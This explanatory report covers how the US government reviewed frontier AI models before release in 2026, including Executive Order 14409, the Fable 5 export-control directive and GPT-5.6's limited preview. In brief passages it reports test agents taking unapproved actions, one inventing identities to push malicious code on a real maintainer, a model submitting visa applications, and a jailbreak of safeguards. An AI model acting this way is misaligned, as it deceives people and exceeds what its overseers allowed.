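# Government review of frontier AI models: clear standards and the burden of review as capabilities grow

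## What is government review of a frontier AI model?

In a government review of a frontier AI model, a state body, or someone working for one, examines a highly capable AI system to find out what it can do and, in some schemes, to decide whether the developer may release it to the public. A model is the trained software inside a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Reviewers look mainly for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A review done before the model is released is usually called a pre-deployment review.

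The United States made its first review agreements with AI developers in August 2024. For nearly two years, review meant that a few companies let government scientists try their models and comment. In 2026, the government forced one developer to withdraw models from public use and asked another to hold a model back, without publishing criteria for either decision. Developers now want to know whether they can learn the standard in advance, and how burdensome review will become as models improve and there is more to test.

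The usual definition of a frontier model comes from *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a UK government paper for the 2023 AI safety summit. It defines one as a general-purpose model that can do many kinds of task and matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day. The frontier is therefore a moving, relative benchmark, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out. A model can stop being a frontier model because rivals have passed it, even though the model itself, including whatever made it dangerous, has not changed.

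A law needs a more precise definition of "frontier model" than conversation does, because companies must be able to tell whether the law applies to them. Policymakers have used several terms, including "dual-use foundation model" in President Biden's 2023 order on AI and "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats these as different attempts to describe the same category of model and warns that a law using such a term without defining it would have an unacceptably uncertain scope.

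### The four parts of a review

A complete review has a trigger, an evaluation, a decision on whether the model meets a release standard, and a remedy. Many existing schemes lack at least one of these.

The trigger is the test that decides whether a model is subject to review, and a model that meets it is called a covered model. Biden's order set its trigger by the amount of computation used in training. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026, sets one by hacking ability, which the government measures with a classified benchmark. The scheme is voluntary, so "covered" means only that the government would like to review the model. Developers can decline to take part but can't decline the label, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's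 *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

The next step is evaluation. Most of this work is capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do. Testers often want the model without its safeguards (the refusals, monitoring and access limits that restrain harmful use) to see its full ability. In late July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 tests of agents, which are models equipped with tools that can act on their own over many steps. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions that nobody had approved. One agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) cautions that these conditions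 differ considerably from ordinary commercial use. It adds that any legal duty to test would have to specify whether it covers the bare model or the agent with its tools and credentials.

To decide whether a model can be released without restriction, a reviewer must compare an evaluation's findings with a release standard, the condition the model must meet. For example, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) cites the UK institute's finding on Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws set off the American debate in April 2026. Mythos could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take a person 20 hours. The test doesn't establish whether that is too much capability for unrestricted release. Someone has to set that limit, either before the test or after seeing the result.

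The remedy is what a government does about a model that falls short. It may attach conditions to the release, as when OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 in June 2026 only to a small group of partners. It may also delay or refuse the release, or recall a model already in use. Recall works when the developer runs the model on its own servers, but it does little against an open-weight model, whose internal settings anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw copies that people already have.

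### Forms of review

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of governments' capacity to manage AI, groups approval, licensing, filing, suspension and withdrawal together as deployment control, although these measures give a government very different powers.

| Form | What it lets a government do |
|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Examine a model if the developer agrees, and offer advice |
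| Notification | Learn that a model exists or is on the way, and demand set information about it |
| Audit | Have an outside examiner check a developer's practices and claims |
| Mandatory evaluation | Insist on testing a model before release, with no say over the release |
| Licensing | Forbid release until it consents |
| Recall | Suspend or withdraw a model already in use |

One form of review can easily become another. Biden's 2023 order was a notification scheme that required developers of models trained on very large amounts of computing power to tell the government before training and to hand over safety test results. It did not ask for the models themselves, which is why Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* argues that the voluntary 2026 order goes further than the compulsory 2023 one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA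 for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines how notification could expand in stages. A company would first announce a planned training run, later submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually perhaps wait for approval before starting.

An audit focuses on the company rather than on a single model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes audits in which third parties assess a developer's safety and security practices. These audits need not delay any particular release.

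Licensing is the most debated form of review. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell call it approval regulation and define it as requiring a minimum amount of experimentation and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. The familiar example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that a law could leave agencies free to adapt the details.

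Positions differ largely on who should decide whether a model is released. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for mandatory vetting with the power to refuse release, since a company can leave a voluntary arrangement at any time. OpenAI would accept compulsory federal evaluation of the most capable models but does not want regulators to decide on deployment, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Ball and Frazier favour a voluntary test of two or three weeks. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, opposes any approval step and expects that officials would use one to punish companies out of political favour.

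There is also de facto licensing, in which release needs government consent in practice though no law requires it. The Center for American Progress applies the term to the United States since June 2026, when the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models and OpenAI, two weeks later, accepted a request to limit its own release. The sequence of events fits the term, and it is reasonable to infer, though not established, that OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic.

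### Who does the reviewing

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* records that in August 2024 the institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. The Commerce Department described its task as evaluating and enhancing American innovation while keeping commercial systems secure.

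On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The purposes NIST lists are information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a better understanding within government, and they do not include setting a pass mark.

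SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, though Meta did not. The same article describes CAISI as weak. It has no permanent legal standing, and one director lost the job after four days because of White House officials' concerns about his ties to Anthropic. Rozen reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department took the details off its website within a week of the May announcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements made no provision for public transparency about the tests.

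CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", an instruction they have followed unevenly, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's website uses both names for the centre, which still leads unclassified evaluations and works through voluntary agreements.

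The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends military networks, handles classified work. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department were already disagreeing in May over who should test models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The June order favored the spy agencies. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered, and NIST is one of several bodies with a right to be consulted on the scheme. The NSA is also a customer. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, and Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" could mean using a model as well as testing it. An agency that wants a model for its own work has a reason to see it early that is unrelated to whether the model should be released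 to the public.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, compared with the $15 million that Third Way reports for CAISI, its American counterpart. It tests leading models before and after release and has run joint tests with CAISI. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily give it early access to their main models. The responsible minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended this voluntary system but has not ruled out legislation.

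### Why an executive order is not enough

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can use one to direct the NSA to build a benchmark. But an agency needs statutory authority from Congress to make a private company hand over a model, and an executive order can only direct the agency to use that authority. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure industrial supplies for national defence.

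In what they call a preliminary reading, Ball and Frazier found no statute they trusted to support compulsory vetting. Parts of the Defense Production Act let the president prioritise defence contracts or subsidise the production of critical goods. Another part lets the government gather information from firms to find weak points in supply chains, typically by taking testimony or inspecting their books and property. Requiring a firm to hand over an unreleased model for testing doesn't fit neatly under any of these powers. Ball and Frazier dismiss the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act more quickly, because using either would require an interpretation that courts would be unlikely to accept.

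Executive Order 14409 stays within these limits. It asks for up to 30 days of access and disclaims any mandatory licensing. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer cannot sue under the order over its treatment. But the government can restrict a model without having the power to demand it for testing, and the Commerce Department did so through export controls five weeks after Ball and Frazier published.

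### Clarity and burden

A review standard is clear if developers can predict the result, the reviewer treats like cases alike, and developers can contest the decision. Answering developers' questions on request doesn't meet this test. The June order lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered, which helps the developer who asks but doesn't help others predict how the next model will be treated.

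Burden is the cost of review to developers, users and the state. It has four parts:

- **Testing cost** is the staff, computing time and secure facilities that evaluation uses up, on both sides.
- **Delay** is the time a finished model waits. An earlier draft of the June order envisaged 90 days, and David Sacks, the White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to it, said the cut to 30 would let laboratories comply without postponing releases.
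- **Restricted access** falls on users, including official ones: parts of the NSA temporarily lost Anthropic's Mythos 5 during the export control dispute.
- **Uncertainty** makes companies comply with more than the rule demands, or with less, and pay for it later.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends keeping burdens proportionate to risk. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British regulation, argues that strict rules in one country may deny its citizens the benefits of AI while barely reducing the global danger, but that having no rules leaves the country with few tools if harm occurs.

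Clear standards reduce the fourth of these burdens but may increase the others. A simple trigger, such as a fixed amount of training computation, is easy to apply, and developers can tell before training starts whether a model will need review. But it may send harmless models through weeks of tests while missing a dangerous one that was trained more efficiently. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions. That would correct some of these errors, but each exemption requires a judgement, which takes time and is harder for the next developer to predict.

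## How did the United States review models in 2026?

A developer imposed the first restriction of the year. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations, but not the general public, access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. By June, according to InfoQ (2026), Mythos had found 23,019 issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity.

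By the end of April, White House officials were already taking positions on how widely Anthropic, a private company, should distribute Mythos. They met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, when the administration wanted wider access to the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Later that month they told Anthropic, without issuing a legal order, that they opposed its plan to give about 70 more companies access, which would have brought the total to roughly 120 organisations. They cited computing capacity and security, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

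### The May drafts and the length of the window

In May the White House drafted an executive order that would set a procedure for such dealings. Developers could volunteer a model for government testing before release, and much of the argument was about how long the government should have it. One version allowed up to 90 days, and some companies wanted closer to 14, according to sources quoted by The Portland Medium. Ball and Frazier proposed two or three weeks, close to the companies' figure.

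Accounts of the draft differ on whether 90 days was the minimum or the maximum time between submitting a model and releasing it. SiliconANGLE (2026) described a call for developers to submit models "at least" 90 days before release, while Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* has "up to" 90 days. Gizmodo's version is more likely to be right because it drew on a leaked copy of the draft.

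The argument for a long window was that government testers and selected companies could find and patch vulnerabilities before attackers had the same model. The government also wanted to do more of the testing itself. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes a former federal official who said that earlier evaluations had involved "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, and that agencies now felt ready to examine a model on their own.

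The argument against review was that it would delay releases. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), two legal scholars who supported the order, accepted in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a laboratory taking part would ship later than one that didn't. They also doubted that CAISI had the resources to do the reviews, and cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had counted six model releases in one three-month span. At that rate, if every release had needed review, about six models would have been under review at any time with a 90-day window, about two with a 30-day window, and about one with a 14-day window.

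The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing on 21 May and called it off about three hours beforehand, when some were already in the air. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and feared it would weaken the American lead over China. David Sacks had phoned him that morning and, by Frazier and Rozenshtein's account, passed on the industry's worry that a voluntary system could become de facto licensing, although a clause in the draft already said it created no licensing requirement. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly opposed the draft too, while OpenAI reportedly supported it, according to SiliconANGLE.

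Trump also faced pressure in the other direction. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures aligned with Trump's movement had urged him to make testing mandatory, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* also found many differences of opinion inside the administration about how much protection was appropriate.

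Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Senior aides had persuaded him that the administration couldn't put off a framework indefinitely, according to the University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The revision changed the window to 30 days and little else of substance. It also made a small addition, that the commerce secretary would work through the director of NIST, according to the comparison of the texts in Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

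### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Most of the order is about defending the government's own computer systems. Section 3 covers the review of models and gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The order cites no particular statute for the president's authority, only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States".

The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities," so a model would not be covered for being unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop the benchmark and set a threshold score above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes the final determination. The White House order can be read as letting the director choose only the threshold,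 but Washington Technology reads it as also letting the director decide which models meet it.

The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. The Commerce Department isn't on that list, although it houses CAISI, the government's most experienced tester of these models. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm Latham & Watkins concluded that developers of models with significant cyber abilities should expect to have to ask the government whether they are covered.

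The framework was to offer developers three things:

- a way to ask whether a model still under development is covered;
- terms for giving the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against leaks by insiders;
- a joint process for choosing "trusted partners", outside organisations that would get the model early in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

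The order's window of up to 30 days comes before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", so the model goes to the government first, then to partners, then to the public. News reports, including one by Fortune (2026), described the window as up to a month before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last, so a developer planning a launch knows the maximum length of the first wait but not of the whole process.

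Section 3 also contains no release standard. It sets out how a model becomes covered and who may then examine it, but does not define an acceptable test result or specify any consequence for a bad one. This matters less legally because a developer that has volunteered a model remains free to release it.

The last clause of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because it only prevents agencies from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence. Section 5 expressly preserves any powers they hold under other laws.

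### The export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards.

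Three days after the launch, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government cited "national security authorities", but names no statute or regulation. It also says the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

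Export controls restrict the transfer of goods and technology to foreigners, so the directive did not formally restrict American users. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they could establish their users' nationality.

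The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon had found one that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and the government learned of their report. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. It tested other models on the same material and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It argued that if every developer had to recall a product over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, and it called for a statutory process instead.

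Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small. On 12 June it said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company said that every other model it tried could do this too, including its small Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but the government has not published its own evidence, so outsiders can't check Anthropic's account against it.

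The administration presented the block as temporary from early on. Sacks wrote that it hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would go "back into general release" as soon as possible, InfoQ reported. The restrictions then came off in stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Directive arrives; Anthropic disables both models for all users |
| 26 June | Government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
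| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Press accounts differ on how long the episode lasted. Bove (2026), writing in Fortune, gives two weeks, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* gives roughly three. By Anthropic's dates, the controls lasted 18 days, and the public had no access to Fable 5 for about 19.

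The reason the controls ended is less clear than the date. Anthropic's explanation is partly technical. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which now blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extraordinarily strong. The Next Web attributes the decision to Anthropic's security commitments. The company had promised the government earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards meant for them. It also promised quick notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for government tests. According to Bove, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

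All of these conditions may have played a part, but they are of different kinds. A developer can test whether a classifier blocks a known technique and decide whether to sign a commitment, but it can't measure "alignment" with national interests in advance. Testing beforehand also didn't give Anthropic much protection. The government took part in the tests of Fable's safeguards but still restricted the model three days after launch.

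### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6. It had been showing officials the model's abilities since before the Anthropic directive. On Wednesday 24 June, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the model would first go only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, according to The Information. The same day he discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" it, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

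The request came from two White House offices, one headed by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy. Axios reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The offices issued no directive with the request, and the framework meant to govern such requests was not due for another five weeks. According to the source, the reason was that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. This comparison with a rival's product gives developers some idea of what will attract attention, but how similar a model must be is still a matter of opinion.

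OpenAI's internal safety policy sets its own threshold, a "Critical" level of cyber ability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the flagship version, Sol, fell short of that level. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't produce a complete, working attack on its own. OpenAI added that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

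The preview began on 26 June. It covered all three versions of the model, including Terra, a cheaper version that OpenAI described as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already public. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step that should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the model from users who needed it, including cyber defenders.

It is unclear how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was participating. Axios called the partners "government-approved", and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the administration would approve customers case by case, under criteria nobody had explained.

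CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light". OpenAI widened the preview globally that day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. It launched all three versions on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The White House denied that companies need government permission to release a model. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios for *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that decisions about release "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June order as proof, and the order indeed does not require permission. But the official's account is harder to reconcile with Lutnick's reported wish that the government had approved the model,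 and it omits the export controls that Commerce had lifted a week earlier.

### The unpublished framework and later releases

On Monday 3 August, a White House official announced that the voluntary framework was finished by the deadline. The official would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, staff from leading technology companies went through the framework at the White House.

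The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. The official responded that unclassified material need not be broadcast "to everyone". A large developer with access to the framework could therefore read and comment on the terms for handing over a model, while a smaller one left out might not know what they were.

The main detail reported about the framework is that it would exempt open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three anonymous people familiar with the policy. The text of the framework is still unavailable, so the report is credible but unconfirmed. Open models were less capable than the best American closed models at the time, so exempting them would add little security risk. But the order defines a covered model by cyber ability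 alone, regardless of how the developer distributes it. An open-weight model that crossed the classified threshold would therefore be covered under the order but exempt under the framework, and nobody could recall it once its weights were released.

CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September. It is unclear whether officials have released or revised it since.

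There is also little public information about how later models passed through the framework. On 1 September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). As in June, the public got a guarded version and selected partners got a less restricted one. In October Anthropic expanded the programme through which security professionals can apply for its advanced cyber capabilities, with three tiers of access, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. It is not publicly clear how the government examined GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2, or whether it asked for any limits on them. The GPT-5.6 case, which took place before the framework existed, is therefore still the best-documented example of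 a review before release.

### The September accord and the December deadlines

In the autumn the administration opened a second track, a voluntary accord on AI safety that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies as SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta signed although it had stayed out of CAISI's testing agreements in May. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement, did not sign, and neither did Amazon, whose researchers' report had led to the June directive.

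On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to deal with the companies (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is one of the vice chairs. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, and the incident prompted the force's first "action", according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), published on 13 October. Two days later, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the force had formally adopted its charter. The force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

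The accord had four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the force and the companies agreed on some, which the White House then published:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
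| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum in-house standards for these controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

These are audit measures, so no model has to wait for them. The companies will write the minimum standards themselves. They must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and Faisal noted that there is no penalty for missing a deadline. The new controls are supposed to monitor certain "key areas", which the parties have yet to fully define, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's coverage of the meeting.

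## What do critics say is undefined, and must it be secret?

Critics of the 2026 reviews include former advisers to both the Biden and Trump administrations, think tanks on the left and right, and the software industry's trade association. Most accept that the government should test powerful models, but they object that a developer can't find out which models need review, what result is good enough, how long a review can take, who gets early access, or how to dispute a decision. Some of these rules may be in the unpublished framework, but publishing it would not supply any that don't exist, and some may not.

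### Which models are covered

The June order covers a model if its hacking ability crosses a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets this threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework applies to closed-source models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the White House briefing on 4 August told Nolan that neither term had a clear definition. "National security risk" could cover more than hacking, so a developer whose model is mediocre at hacking but unusually good at biology couldn't tell from these terms whether the model was covered.

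Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that some people who attended the briefing felt officials had given them little guidance, while others replied that the framework was meant to change as the technology did. Officials also told the companies that they might later extend the framework to open-weight models. More than two months after officials finished the framework, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare) which models it covered and who had a copy.

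### What a model must show to be released

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration and co-author of *Kicking the Tires*, made the broadest complaint. On 26 June, the day OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that "nobody" knew the requirements for getting a licence. He meant it literally, because even the administration didn't seem to him to know what safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

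Ball had left government by then, but other evidence fits the claim. Officials were still arguing over who was in charge. According to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokesperson said the two men were working closely together. If they did disagree about who should run the response, they are unlikely to have agreed on a pass mark.

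The framework came out five weeks after Ball wrote, and it may contain a release standard, although the order didn't require one. Theresa Payton, the White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told Mitchell in August that nobody had a great understanding of what would put their model "in the penalty box".

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks, so they had neither done the groundwork nor hired the experts they needed. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) quotes Khan calling the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" of approval.

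Khan's charge is only partly fair. CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations by May, so the government had people who knew how to test a model. How much they influenced the decisions is less clear, since the directive to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department's leadership and the request to OpenAI from two White House offices. Khan also said the administration had caused an "almost complete moratorium on new releases". That was close to true for the most capable models at the end of June, but within two weeks both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general release.

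Without a standard, it is also hard to check whether the government treats similar models alike. The Cato Institute judged the Anthropic directive against four principles of the rule of law:

- **Publicity:** people know the rules that govern them.
- **Prospectivity:** they know the rules early enough to follow them.
- **Legality:** officials act only where they have clear authority.
- **Generality:** officials treat like cases alike.

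Cato argued that the directive fell short on each. On generality, it said that other laboratories also offered models with advanced cyber abilities, so if those abilities justified restricting Anthropic, the administration should have sent letters to those laboratories too. Anthropic's tests support this, since GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, could identify the same software flaws.

The government could reply that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were not alike. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, so a gap in those safeguards might have exposed much more capability than GPT-5.5 has, even if the jailbreak Amazon found exposed little. Two weeks after restricting Anthropic, the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability. But OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received a binding order after launch. Outsiders can't tell whether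 officials were responding to a difference between the models or between the companies.

### When the clock starts and stops

The Brennan Center says it is "anybody's guess" what happens if the government's 30 days run out before the tests are finished, or while the government and the developer still disagree about a fix. The developer is formally allowed to release the model anyway, but it would risk legal and financial retaliation. The Brennan Center adds that after the Anthropic directive, a developer can't even be sure the government will wait for the 30 days to end.

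The burden of review also depends on when the 30 days start. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible rather than earlier versions. Testers then see nearly the same model that the public will get. But the developer mostly has to wait during the 30 days, when it could have been finishing its own work if it had been able to submit an earlier version.

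Work on the model might have to stop during the review. Nolan, citing Axios, wrote that submitted models would stay in high-security environments where "employees would be limited from accessing" them. Nolan took this to include the developer's own staff. If that is right, engineers might be unable to fix problems during the review, and the company would temporarily lose a tool it may already be using internally.

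### Who becomes a trusted partner

Early access is meant to help trusted partners secure their systems, but it can give them a commercial advantage over competitors that have to wait. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that about 100 organisations have such access and that the government has published no eligibility criteria.

Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, described a hypothetical abuse in which the administration gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election, denies it to the Democratic National Committee, and keeps both decisions secret. The concern is that no public rule forbids this and outsiders wouldn't find out.

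It's also unclear whether foreign governments can be partners. The European Union declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, and Britain did not respond. Conner asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, it could cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which relies on voluntary early access to American models.

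A lawsuit in October produced some evidence about how the selection works. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an index of documents that the government refused to release. The index includes 28 records that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Nearly all are emails to AI laboratories, and the earliest dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's preview began. The government said it drew the partner names from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

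This suggests that developers propose customers and the government approves them. If so, the government had more control than OpenAI implied when it wrote only that it had told officials who was taking part. This is an inference, because the public description of the index doesn't identify the laboratories.

### How to contest a decision

An American agency ordinarily makes a rule by publishing a proposal, taking comments and explaining its final decision, and the people affected can challenge the rule in court. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass rulemaking and accountability in the courts.

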